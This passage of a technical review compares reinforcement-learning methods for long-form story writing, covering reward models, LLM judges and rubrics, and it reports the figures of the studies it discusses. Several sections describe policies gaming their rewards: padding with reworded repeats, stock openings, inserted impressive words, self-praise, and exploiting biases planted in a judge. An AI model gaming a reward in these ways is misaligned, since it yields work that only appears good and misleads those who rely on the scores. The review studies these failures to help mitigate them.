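This stops a reward with large numbers from dominating the others, but it also gives each reward equal weight even when the texts hardly differ on it. Suppose four essays have writing scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 and equal format rewards. All are long enough except the best one, which is 2% below the minimum length and so has a length reward of 0.98 instead of 1. After normalisation, the writing values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the length values are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Averaging the three rewards gives the best essay −0.11 and the two middle essays 0.19. Training therefore makes the best essay less probable because it is about 50 words short.

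The final model also had extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, before 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The table compares it with simpler versions, a model trained to imitate long texts, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. WritingBench uses a small critic model to score texts from 1 to 10. Arena-Write has an LLM judge compare answers to 100 prompts and converts the wins and losses into a rating.

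| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Final LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 | 1,447 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1,343 |

Wu and colleagues built their writing reward from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the Arena-Write judge, so part of the gain may reflect biases shared by the reward and the judge. But LongWriter-Zero also beat six strong models when GPT-4.1 was the judge, with win rates above 62%. Three human annotators compared it with two of those models and also preferred it, although they declared more ties.

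None of this tests long-range consistency. The instructions for the LLM judges cover relevance, writing quality, creativity, detail and style. They include consistency of style but not of facts, and they allow "properly justified repetition". LongWriter-Zero's lowest score across WritingBench's six subject areas was in literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6.

### Padding, stock openings and impressive words

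Wu and colleagues describe three ways the policy gamed its rewards. It often began with formulas such as "Early morning...", which reliably scored well on the writing reward. It repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, and these near-copies were harder to detect than exact ones. It also inserted sophisticated-sounding words where the meaning didn't require them, because the reward model had a mild bias towards such words.

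LongWriter-Zero reports that adding stronger checks for repetition substantially reduced the most common forms of reward hacking but did not eliminate them. It gives no figures for how often each form occurred. The repetition resembles what happened with BLEURT in translation, but here the length reward directly encouraged padding.

One of their sample stories contains a plain contradiction. The prompt asked for a 400-word ghost story with "clear logic". The model's plan has the narrator's mother die in childbirth and includes a reminder to check for logical inconsistencies. The story then opens with the narrator's memory of a childhood rocking chair, with "my mom's hands on my shoulders, rocking me to sleep". In the next paragraph, the nursery has been locked since "my mom died there, giving birth to me". Nothing in the plan suggests a twist that would explain this. The rocking chair also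 moves from the living room to the nursery. One story can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a policy trained on whole-text scores can make them in fluent text, even with an explicit plan.

### Why one score can depend on local features

A reward model trained on preferences only has to score the preferred text higher, and it can use any features that predict people's choices. Polished wording is visible in every paragraph, but a contradiction may occur once in several thousand words, and many readers will miss it. The reward model can therefore predict most choices from wording alone, even though it receives the whole text.

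Small local bonuses also add up. Suppose a scorer adds 0.05 for each impressive word and the policy inserts 20 of them, for a gain of 1. Based on how rarely hurried readers noticed contradictions in ConStory-Bench, a scorer trained on their preferences would deduct about 0.35 per contradiction. The policy could then add two contradictions and still gain about 0.30 overall.

The deduction is also hard to learn from, because it is small compared with the other differences between stories. If those differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a story with one contradiction will outscore a consistent one about 40% of the time, and GRPO will then favour the inconsistent story. Consistent stories still have the advantage over many samples, but the policy can learn much faster to use impressive words.

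### Few contradictions, poor stories

Two later evaluations of LongWriter-Zero seem to disagree. In ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues measured 0.669 contradictions per 10,000 words, close to the scores of much larger models. But the POLARIS paper, which presents a later story-writing system that uses a detailed rubric as its reward, gave LongWriter-Zero −27.1 for story quality and found that its stories were far too long and very repetitive.

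Both results can be right because none of the 19 kinds of error in ConStory-Bench is repetition, and a reworded copy of a scene usually restates the same facts without contradicting them. Repetition also makes the story longer, which lowers its error density. Adding 5,400 words of repetition to an 8,000-word story with one contradiction would lower the density from 1.25 to 0.75 errors per 10,000 words.

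The story lengths in ConStory-Bench support the same conclusion. The prompts asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, but LongWriter-Zero's stories averaged 13,393, even though its training included a reward for the right length. Since an English word usually takes slightly more than one token, the average story probably exceeded the 14,000-token output limit used in training. The extra length also helped it in Li and colleagues' other ranking, which favours long stories and placed it third of 21 systems, behind GPT-5-Reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

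Padding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. LongWriter-Zero averaged only 0.53 detected errors per story, which is low for texts of that length. Dividing those errors by the average story length gives a density of about 0.40, similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.41 by the same method. The published figure of 0.669 is higher because it averages the densities of individual stories. The model did especially well on facts and details, where only GPT-5-Reasoning had a lower density. Without a count of how much of each story was repetition, it is unclear how much of this reflects real consistency. Two researchers worked on both LongWriter-Zero and ConStory-Bench, though an automatic checker counted the errors.

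### A reward model that compares two answers

Jia and colleagues replaced the single-number score with a comparison. Their reward model receives two answers to the same request, writes criteria for that request, discusses both answers against those criteria, and then scores each from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences and rewarded it for scoring the preferred text higher.

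Writing-Zero trains its writing model by having it produce a group of 16 answers to a request and picking one at random as the reference. A reward model compares the other answers with the reference, giving +1 to those that beat it and −1 to the rest. These values replace GRPO's normalised rewards. If fewer than 4 or more than 12 answers beat the reference, the whole group is discarded. Because the reference comes from the policy's own answers, the standard rises as the policy improves, and the policy can't keep gaining reward for a feature that all its answers already have. However, an answer gets the same reward whether it beats the reference narrowly or clearly.

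Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero in this way from Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they trained the same base model with GRPO on an ordinary single-number reward model. The in-house score comes from another learned scorer, which they trained on human judgments of answers to their test prompts.

| Training | WritingBench | In-house score | Average length | Self-explanation |
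|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Single-number reward | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Comparison (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Imitation | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

Self-explanation means text added after the answer to justify or praise it. It makes up 22% of the output under the single-number reward and 4% under the comparison, and it accounts for about three fifths of the difference in length. Jia and colleagues do not give the unit of length. Their data are mostly in Chinese, so the lengths could be in characters or tokens, not English words.

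The model trained on the single-number reward also began to write gibberish, and its output became largely unreadable, yet its WritingBench score of 8.87 is the highest in the table, above LongWriter-Zero's 8.69. A high WritingBench score is therefore weak evidence of good writing, though this does not mean LongWriter-Zero's texts are bad. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that the benchmark's small critic model may be vulnerable to tricks with words and sentences.

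The single-number reward model was also more accurate than the comparison model on held-out human preferences. It picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time on a test of creative writing, compared with 57.5% for the comparison model, and 62.8% compared with 54.8% on a test of everyday writing. As with the translation scorers, accuracy on existing texts was a poor guide to how well a scorer would work as a reward. But Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the reward model, so either change could explain the difference in results.

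Human readers saw a smaller benefit. Jia and colleagues applied both kinds of reward to a model that had already learned to write by imitation. On 166 prompts, raters preferred the comparison-trained version to the original model by 47 to 13, with 106 ties. They preferred it to the version trained on the single-number reward by only 28 to 18, with 120 ties. If raters had no real preference between those two versions, chance would produce a split at least this uneven in the 46 untied comparisons nearly one time in five.

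The comparison-trained version also still explained its own writing. When asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, the version trained with the single-number reward wrote four different cards and listed the ideas behind them. The comparison-trained version wrote one card but added a list of five points explaining its design.

### What comparisons can and cannot detect

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give a formula for when comparisons help. Suppose a judge chooses between two texts by the same policy. Let |Δ| be the difference in their true quality and q the probability that the judge picks the better one. The average gain over taking one text at random is

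Gain = E[ |Δ| · (q − ½) ]

If one text has a quality of 0.6 and the other 0.4, a judge who is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02. A judge who prefers the worse text 60% of the time loses the same amount. Comparing texts avoids some problems with absolute scores, but if two stories differ only in a contradiction the judge does not notice, q is ½ and the gain is zero, however many comparisons the judge makes.

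Their experiments concern short fiction. As a baseline, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on absolute scores from an LLM judge with a fixed rubric. The reward kept rising, but the model's win rate against its starting version levelled off at around 55–65%. Its stories repeated more n-grams, and a few contained stray non-English words.

Motwani and colleagues instead use a frozen copy of the starting model to compare stories on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. They add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. They chose this interval after training models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. On average across several criteria, performance on the trained criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after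 about 100 steps and then declined.

On Motwani and colleagues' fiction benchmark, the full method beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, while the fixed rubric with absolute scores beat it 57.5% of the time. Using comparisons on all criteria from the start gave a win rate of 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually with absolute scores gave only 55.7%, so most of the benefit came from the comparisons. Adding a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, to the full method lowered its win rate to 50.5%, cancelling nearly all the improvement on this benchmark. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the method improves short stories, but they did not count contradictions or test long stories.

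### Judges with a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the biases themselves. Their reward was

r = J + 0.5 · b

where J is an LLM judge's score on a rubric, and b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Because the researchers recorded J separately, they could tell when the reward was rising without any improvement in J.

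They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and on health questions, with one bias at a time. It learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. On health questions, exploitation became clear after 68 steps for blessings, 91 for the favoured words and 460 for self-praise. Exploitation took longer to emerge when the rewarded feature was more common in bad answers than in good ones early in training, as self-praise was. When a feature often accompanies good answers, training that reinforces those answers also makes the feature more common, before the policy begins to exploit it separately. If the same holds for fiction, a bias towards polished prose should be among the first that a story generator exploits, because good stories tend to have polished prose.

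Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. The model's WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 3.3 with the bonus and to 4.1 without it, so even the ordinary rubric did not help writing in general. After training on instructions, however, the model trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge (10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus). Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also rewards some of the habits the model had learned.

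### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, try to catch such habits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 of the policy's recent outputs together with their rewards. It looks for bad habits in the outputs that scored well and can write one new penalty. A smaller LLM judge then checks every output against the current list, and the reward becomes

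r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

where r_RM is the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. A penalty leaves the list once the outputs no longer trigger it.

For creative writing, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on short-story prompts. They measured quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where an LLM judge scores stories on 22 criteria, for a total between 0 and 100.

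| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while story quality fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties prevented most of the decline and raised peak quality, although the reward-model score was lower. However, the language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark. In a separate experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other judges, and the result held. They report no such check for the stories and no human ratings of them.

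In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They retrained the reward model with about 15,000 added pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known tricks. The policy then learned mostly different tricks, and quality again fell while the reward rose. Pang and colleagues had recommended repeated rounds of such retraining with fresh human ratings, so a single round without new ratings does not fully test their proposal.

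The 15 penalties for creative writing roughly show which flaws a whole-text reward model fails to penalize. Several apply to overlong stories, such as those that add one epilogue after another or repeat the same confrontation with new villains. Others apply to stock plots, such as those in which sceptics change their minds after a short speech. One applies when a story changes a character's name partway through, such as a cereal mascot who is first "Toby" and then "the Tiger".

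That penalty is direct evidence of broken entity continuity in stories the reward model scored relatively well, since a new penalty could be added only with examples from at least two prompts. It also shows that an LLM judge can explicitly deduct points for a long-range fault if another model has identified and described the fault in a small sample of stories. But the penalty was added at step 110, when the policy was already training under other penalties, so it does not show that the reward model made such errors more common.

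## POLARIS: a detailed rubric as the reward for stories

Developers can list faults before training starts instead of adding penalties as faults turn up. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge a rubric of six merits and ten faults, including one for contradictions, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the judge's scores. LLM judges rated the trained model's stories far above the starting model's, even when the requested length was three times that of the longest training story. They also found the stories more coherent. Human raters preferred the trained model too, but still complained of contradictory details.

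### Six merits and ten faults

The training data were 1,388 human-written short stories of at most 4,000 words each, taken from 100 anthologies. For each story, a language model generated a prompt that could have led to it. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, then wrote stories for these prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them. Training took 160 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty and cost just under $500.

| | Dimensions and maximum points |
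|---|---|
| Merits | following the prompt (15); plot, pacing and ending (20); characters (15); voice (15); vivid scenes (20); theme and emotion (15) |
| Faults | breaking the prompt's rules (15); incoherence and inconsistency (20); generic language (15); too much summary (15); over-explanation (15); drift and bloat (20); poor dialogue (15); mechanical errors (8); predictability (8); overwrought language (20) |

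The judge's score is

S = P − N + B − D

where P is the total for merits (up to 100) and N the total for faults (up to 151). B and D are a bonus and a deduction of up to 8 points each for anything the rubric leaves out. S can therefore range from −159 to 108. For every fault it penalises, the judge has to quote the story.

Rubrics rarely give more points to faults than to merits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified almost 13,000 rubric items for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% on items that penalised errors or unwanted content. Training on such rubrics raised the share of satisfied items from 27.6% to 42.5% for required content, but lowered it slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for errors and unwanted content. Contradictions are faults, so a rubric made up mostly of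 merits would tend to give them little weight.

### The reward formula and two repairs

The full reward combines the rubric score with penalties that a program can calculate:

r = (g · S/108 − 1.5 · r_rep − 0.8 · r_len − r_blank) · ℓ

The result cannot go above 2 or below −2. The blank penalty r_blank is 1 for nearly empty outputs, including any under 150 words. The length penalty r_len is zero within a range around the requested length, which for 3,000 words runs from 2,550 to 3,750, and grows outside it. The repetition penalty is

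r_rep = 0.56 · max(0, ρ₄ − 0.08) + 0.24 · ρ_near + 0.4 · ρ_line

with a cap of 1.5. Here ρ₄ is the share of four-word runs that repeat earlier ones anywhere in the story, ρ_near is the share that repeat within a short stretch of text, and ρ_line is the share of duplicate lines. The factor g is normally 1, but it shrinks as repetition increases and falls to zero for outputs that are far from the right length.

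A story of the right length that gets 54 points from the judge earns a reward of 0.50 if it has no repetition. The reward drops to 0.33 if 20% of its four-word runs are repeats, 5% repeat nearby and no line occurs twice. This penalty doesn't apply to the reworded copies that LongWriter-Zero learned to write, but the rubric covers them under over-explanation, which includes repeating a description in slightly different words.

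The last factor, ℓ, is a repair. Rajendhran and colleagues found that short outputs received inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences to find fault with. They therefore multiplied the reward by

ℓ = √(n / n_target)

where n is the story's length and n_target the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. They chose a square root because a dominant length penalty often made training unstable. Together with the length penalty, it is still severe. A 1,500-word answer to a 3,000-word request has a reward of at most 0.47, even with a perfect 108 from the judge, which is less than the 0.50 for the full-length story with 54 points.

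The factor as printed also keeps growing when a story exceeds the requested length. A 3,750-word story would avoid the length penalty and gain 12% in reward just for being longer. The trained model does not seem to have exploited this, since its stories averaged 99% of the requested length for requests of up to 4,000 words.

The second repair addressed purple prose, which models began to write when trained on the merits. Rajendhran and colleagues added overwrought language to the rubric as a fault worth up to 20 points. It covers forced metaphors, sentences that sound literary but mean nothing, and passages with so many comparisons that they become tiring, even if each comparison works. Baldo and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiment with evolving penalties, where the first penalty, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds profound but consists of contradictions or empty repetition.

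The new fault in the rubric did not solve the problem of purple prose. EQ-Bench Longform uses an LLM judge to rate stories on 12 qualities. On its purple prose scale, where 20 is worst, the starting model scored 15.5, the trained model 14.5, and GPT-5.4 6.8. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that this habit may be more deeply rooted in the starting model than other faults are.

### A human story in every comparison group

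Rajendhran and colleagues were concerned that training would stall once the policy's stories all scored about the same. They therefore placed the original human story in each GRPO group alongside five stories by the policy, a method they call human-reference injection. The same judge and formula score all six. The value of the human story in the update is

A_human = α · (r_human − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's five rewards, and α rises to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If those rewards are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story gets 0.60, A_human is 1.13. The policy's own best story gets 1.41, so training makes the human story more probable almost as strongly.

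Rajendhran and colleagues say that the human story maintains the variation in reward within the group. But μ and σ are calculated without it, so the values of the policy's own stories are the same with or without it. The human story acts more like the likelihood loss that Paulus and colleagues mixed into their training on ROUGE, except that here the weight depends on how far the human story outscores the policy's. If the policy's stories scored higher, the update would make the human story less probable.

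### Requests for up to 12,000 words

The main test used 180 new prompts, each with a requested length. GPT-5.4 judged the stories with the same rubric, without knowing the length requested. The last column covers only the longest requests and gives story length as a share of the length requested.

| Model | 1,000–4,000 words | 4,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 68.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 1.00 |
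| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (start) | 35.1 | 8.7 | −11.8 | 0.88 |
| Imitation of the human stories | −53.0 | −66.9 | −71.2 | 0.91 |
| Rubric reward, no human stories | 55.5 | 47.0 | 37.7 | 0.70 |
| Full POLARIS method | 57.4 | 48.2 | 44.1 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.5 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 0.36 |
| LongWriter-Zero | −16.8 | −35.5 | −41.2 | 1.03 |

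For the longest requests, training on the rubric without human stories raised the score by 49.5 points, and adding the human stories raised it by another 6.4. The second gain is much less certain because it comes from 30 prompts and a single training run for each version, and the two versions scored about the same (45.7 and 45.8) on requests of 6,000 to 8,000 words. A model trained only to imitate the same human stories scored far below the starting model, and its stories were on average more than twice as long as requested.

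Other open models failed in three ways as requests grew longer. Qwen3.5-9B wrote stories of about the right length but much lower quality. LongWriter-Zero wrote more than most requests asked for and repeated itself, and 58% of the lines in a typical story duplicated earlier ones. Gemma 4 31B kept its quality but wrote only about a third of the requested length.

POLARIS-9B, the model trained with the full method, also fell short, writing 72% of the requested length. For a 10,000-word request, that is about 7,200 words, which is still much longer than any training story. But the judge didn't know the requested length, so the scores favour models that stop early, for the same reason that short outputs scored too well in training. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore also rescale S to run from 0 to 100 and multiply it by the share of the requested length that the model wrote. Applying this to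 the average scores for the longest requests gives about 55 for POLARIS-9B, 56 for Qwen3.5-27B, 49 for the starting model and 28 for Gemma. The adjustment probably understates differences in quality, because much of the rescaled range covers scores below −60, which few models get.

The test also compares the coherence of the same model's stories before and after training, using EQ-Bench Longform's rating from 0 to 20, again with GPT-5.4 as the judge. From the shortest group of requests to the longest, the rating fell from 10.1 to 6.1 for the starting model but only from 12.6 to 10.9 for POLARIS-9B. Training on this proxy reward therefore seems to have made stories more coherent and slowed the decline with length. POLARIS-9B's shorter stories may explain part of the difference on the longest requests, but it also scored higher on the shortest requests, where both models wrote about the right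 length. The rating covers coherence in general, so it does not show how many contradictions between distant passages the training removed.

The paper also reports average penalties for inconsistency, one of the faults in the rubric, and they show the same pattern. However, the scale of these figures is unclear, because the starting model's average for the longest requests is 22.36 and the rubric allows at most 20 points.

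### What human raters still noticed

Two raters with experience in copyediting or freelance writing scored 60 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS-9B, its starting model and Qwen3.5-27B had each answered the same 20 prompts. Both raters scored every text, so there were 40 comparisons between any two models. POLARIS-9B won 23 comparisons against its starting model, lost 9 and tied 8. Its win rate was 67.5%, counting a tie as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 80%. Against Qwen3.5-27B it won 14, lost 13 and tied 13.

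The prompts included a wedding speech and the background section of a research paper, and some asked for only 500 or 800 words. So the human study supports the claim that POLARIS-9B writes better than its starting model, but it did not test stories of 8,000 words or more.

The comparison with Qwen3.5-27B suggests that the LLM judges may have overrated POLARIS-9B. On EQ-Bench's creative-writing prompts, ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used in training, imply that POLARIS-9B would win about 70% of comparisons with Qwen3.5-27B. Ratings by Claude Sonnet 5, from a different company, imply 61%. The human raters put the figure at 51%. The prompts overlapped only partly, and the human figure could plausibly lie between 41% and 61%, but this is the order one would expect if the policy had partly learned its training judge's preferences.

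Raters liked the trained model's voice and its commitment to the prompt, but repeatedly criticised its heavy, jargon-filled language, confusing transitions and contradictory details. Qwen3.5-27B tended to score higher on coherence and POLARIS-9B on voice, although Rajendhran and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions about individual qualities.

One of the published examples is a story about two Swedish girls who treat a burial-mound ritual as a midnight game. Both raters gave it 2 out of 5 for coherence, while GPT-5.4 gave it 14 out of 20. One rater noticed that "dad's boss" seemed to mean the father himself, a failure of entity continuity. Another prompt asked for a frightening ghost story with clear internal logic. The raters gave the result 3 and 2 for coherence, and one called it "too inconsistent", but the LLM judge gave it 5 out of 5. Rajendhran and colleagues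 chose both stories as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often people and LLM judges disagree.

### Why contradictions survived a rubric that names them

The rubric explicitly instructs the judge to penalise changed facts, and gives the example of a left-handed character who later uses the right hand as the dominant one. Some contradictions may have survived because training was short. Scores on held-out prompts were still rising when training ended, and coherence had already improved. But the rubric's details suggest that more training might not be enough.

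A contradiction lowers a story's score only slightly. The rubric recommends deducting 0 to 4 points for "rare or minor confusion", and a story can regain 4 points with a more distinctive voice or richer scenes. *Writer-R1* (2026), another system that trains writing models on rubric scores, also adds up the scores for all items, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

Noise in the judge's scores can also hide a 4-point deduction. When GPT-5.4 scored the same stories three times with an earlier version of the rubric, the standard deviation per story averaged 8.3 points. If the training judge's scores vary as much and are normally distributed, a story that loses 4 points for a contradiction will still outscore an otherwise equal story without one about 37% of the time, which slows learning.

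The judge also has instructions to ignore "tiny imperfections" and prefer the more generous reading if a choice might be intentional. This leniency makes sense for fiction, where a narrator may lie or misremember, but it could also lead the judge to excuse real mistakes. The judge may also miss a contradiction entirely. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a benchmark for detecting plot holes, points out that the task often requires common sense and knowledge of the world, because the conflicting facts are not always explicit in the text.

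Rajendhran and colleagues did not test how many contradictions their judge detects or how many points it deducts for each. They could have done so with planted contradictions, as in ConStory-Bench. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the judge missed the contradictions or detected them and deducted too little.

More specific instructions may help the judge notice contradictions. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) tests how consistently language models continue a story in a simulated world. It requires an LLM judge to name the earlier fact and the claim that conflicts with it, explain why both cannot be true, and identify which event would have had to come between them. The majority verdict of three such judges agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time on 120 stories. In a small training experiment in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, the consistency judge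 first had to report whether the new chapter contained an explicit factual contradiction. Consistency also had a larger share of the reward there than under the POLARIS rubric, so a serious contradiction could lower the reward more.

### A judge that explains its preference

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead trained the judge itself. Their judge, described in *Rewarding Creativity*, compares two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of both and then chooses between them. They call the whole training method RLCS.

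Professional screenwriters had picked the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs but had not given reasons. To generate reasons, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once with the continuations in each order. They kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained their judge to imitate the analyses. They then trained the judge further with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and weighted confident errors three times as heavily as confident correct verdicts.

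The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on 60.0%, and an ordinary single-number reward model, also with 32 billion parameters, matched them on 54.1%.

The judge then rewarded the policy's stories with +1 or −1, using the same comparison method as Writing-Zero. Human evaluators compared stories for 300 new prompts. They preferred the RLCS stories to those of the model before reinforcement learning by 72.4% to 17.5%, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 59.1% to 25.4%. When only the reward model differed, the version trained with the explaining judge had a win rate of 62.7% against the version trained with the ordinary reward model.

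Li and colleagues credit this last result to the judge's rich, multi-dimensional feedback. But the policy receives only the +1 or −1, not the judge's analysis, so the analysis can help only by improving the verdicts.

Consistency is part of the task, because the policy receives character profiles and a summary of the earlier plot, and the judge checks whether the continuation fits them. But the training stories were excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, far too short to test whether a story contradicts itself thousands of words later. The evaluators also rated coherence from 1 to 12, but the paper reports only their overall preferences.

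### Criteria written for each prompt

POLARIS applies the same 16 dimensions to every story. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, instead had a language model write five criteria for each request. For a wedding blessing these included emotional resonance and conciseness. For long fiction, the instructions suggest plot structure, consistent characters and the resolution of foreshadowing. A second model then compares two answers using these criteria, and the reward is

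R = R_compare + R_plan + R_length

R_compare is 2 for the better answer and −2 for the worse. R_plan is −5 if a long text has no outline or a short text has one, and 0 otherwise. R_length deducts up to 5 points if a text meant to be long is too short or one meant to be short is too long.

For a long story, omitting the outline lowers the reward more than losing the comparison does. If neither answer has a length penalty, a story that wins without an outline gets −3, while one that loses with an outline gets −2. R_plan checks only that an outline exists, and the program removes the outline before the judge reads the story. The policy could therefore write any outline, ignore it and still avoid the penalty for omitting one, although a useful outline may help it win comparisons.

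Training raised the average WritingBench score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and its score for literature and art from 73.7 to 80.8. However, a high WritingBench score is weak evidence of good writing, as the Writing-Zero experiments showed. Training outputs could be at most 4,000 tokens long, including the outline.

Wei and colleagues did not measure consistency separately, and they do not report how often stories contradict themselves with and without an outline. Their example of what goes wrong without one is a ghost story in which a clock strikes six at midnight, then seven, and later eight. They regard this as a failure of structure, although the wrong hours may be deliberate in a ghost story.

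## Rewarding plans that make the real next chapter more likely

An LLM judge can overlook a contradiction or deduct too little for it. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) replaces the judge with published novels. A policy writes a plan for a novel's next chapter, and its reward is how much the plan helps a second language model predict the chapter the novelist wrote. Human raters preferred chapters written from the trained policy's plans to chapters written without a plan by 13 to 4. But the advantage was mainly in creativity and language, and Gurung and Lapata did not count contradictions.

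### The formula

The policy and the generator receive the same background: a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The policy reasons about this material and then writes a plan. The generator writes the chapter from the background and the plan. Both models start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but training changes only the policy.

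Gurung and Lapata call the reward Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. It depends on the generator's perplexity on the real chapter. For a chapter y of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ))

where each probability p(yₜ) also depends on the chapter's earlier tokens. If x is the background and a the plan, the improvement in percent is

I = 100 · (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x))

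If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.6, I is 2%. This small change applies to every token, so for a chapter of 2,500 tokens, about the average in the data, the plan makes the whole chapter roughly 10²² times as probable.

The reward is 0 if the improvement I is below 0.05%, 0.5 up to 1%, 0.9 up to 2%, and 1 above that. The first threshold is low because untrained plans made the real chapter slightly harder to predict on average (−0.06%), so larger gains would have been too rare to learn from. Gurung and Lapata trained the policy with GRPO, using 16 outputs per chapter and a KL penalty close to zero.

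The policy cannot raise this reward by writing predictable prose, because the author's chapter is fixed. Rewarding a model for the likelihood of its own text works much worse. In an experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), such a bonus increased the average answer length from 485 to 1,677 tokens, reduced the share of distinct token pairs from 0.71 to 0.18, and lowered the quality score from 3.98 to 1.91.

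### The books

Gurung and Lapata split 30 novels published in 2024 or later into 22 for training, four for validation and four for testing. They dropped the first two and last two chapters of each book, along with very short and very long chapters, which left 1,004 chapters for training and 181 for testing. Because they split the data by book, the policy could not learn a test book's names or style during training.

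Gurung and Lapata chose recent books so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Llama 3.3 70B, which generated the summaries and character notes, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. The Qwen models came out during 2024, so their training data could include some of the books, but Gurung and Lapata report little evidence of this. The reward formula also gives some protection, because a memorised chapter would be easy to predict without a plan, so adding one could improve the prediction only slightly.

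By design, the sketch in the background covers the whole book, including the ending, and the synopsis gives the main events of the next chapter. The task is therefore closer to expanding an outline than to deciding what happens next. For a new story, someone would first have to write the outline.

### What the raters preferred

Gurung and Lapata compared four ways of writing a chapter: with a trained plan, with an untrained plan, with no plan, and with a generator fine-tuned on the training chapters by maximum likelihood. Raters who worked in creative writing read the background and two versions of a chapter, then answered six questions. Each comparison took them about half an hour.

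Each comparison covered 20 pairs, five from each test book, and one rater judged each pair. The published percentages correspond to the wins and losses below; the remaining pairs were ties.

| Question | Trained plan vs no plan | Trained vs untrained plan | Untrained plan vs no plan | Trained plan vs fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8 | 10–6 | 13–5 | 17–2 |
| Characters | 7–8 | 8–5 | 11–5 | 17–2 |
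| Development | 9–8 | 10–5 | 11–5 | 17–2 |
| Creativity | 13–3 | 12–5 | 8–6 | 16–3 |
| Language | 12–3 | 10–7 | 8–4 | 16–2 |
| Overall | 13–4 | 11–6 | 12–6 | 18–2 |

The wins over the fine-tuned generator mean little, because that model often repeated itself, probably from overfitting to so few books. Comparing trained with untrained plans isolates the effect of the reward. If raters had no preference between those, an overall split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would still occur by chance about one time in three. When three people judged the same pairs, their agreement was also low, at 0.21 for overall quality and 0.10 for characters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

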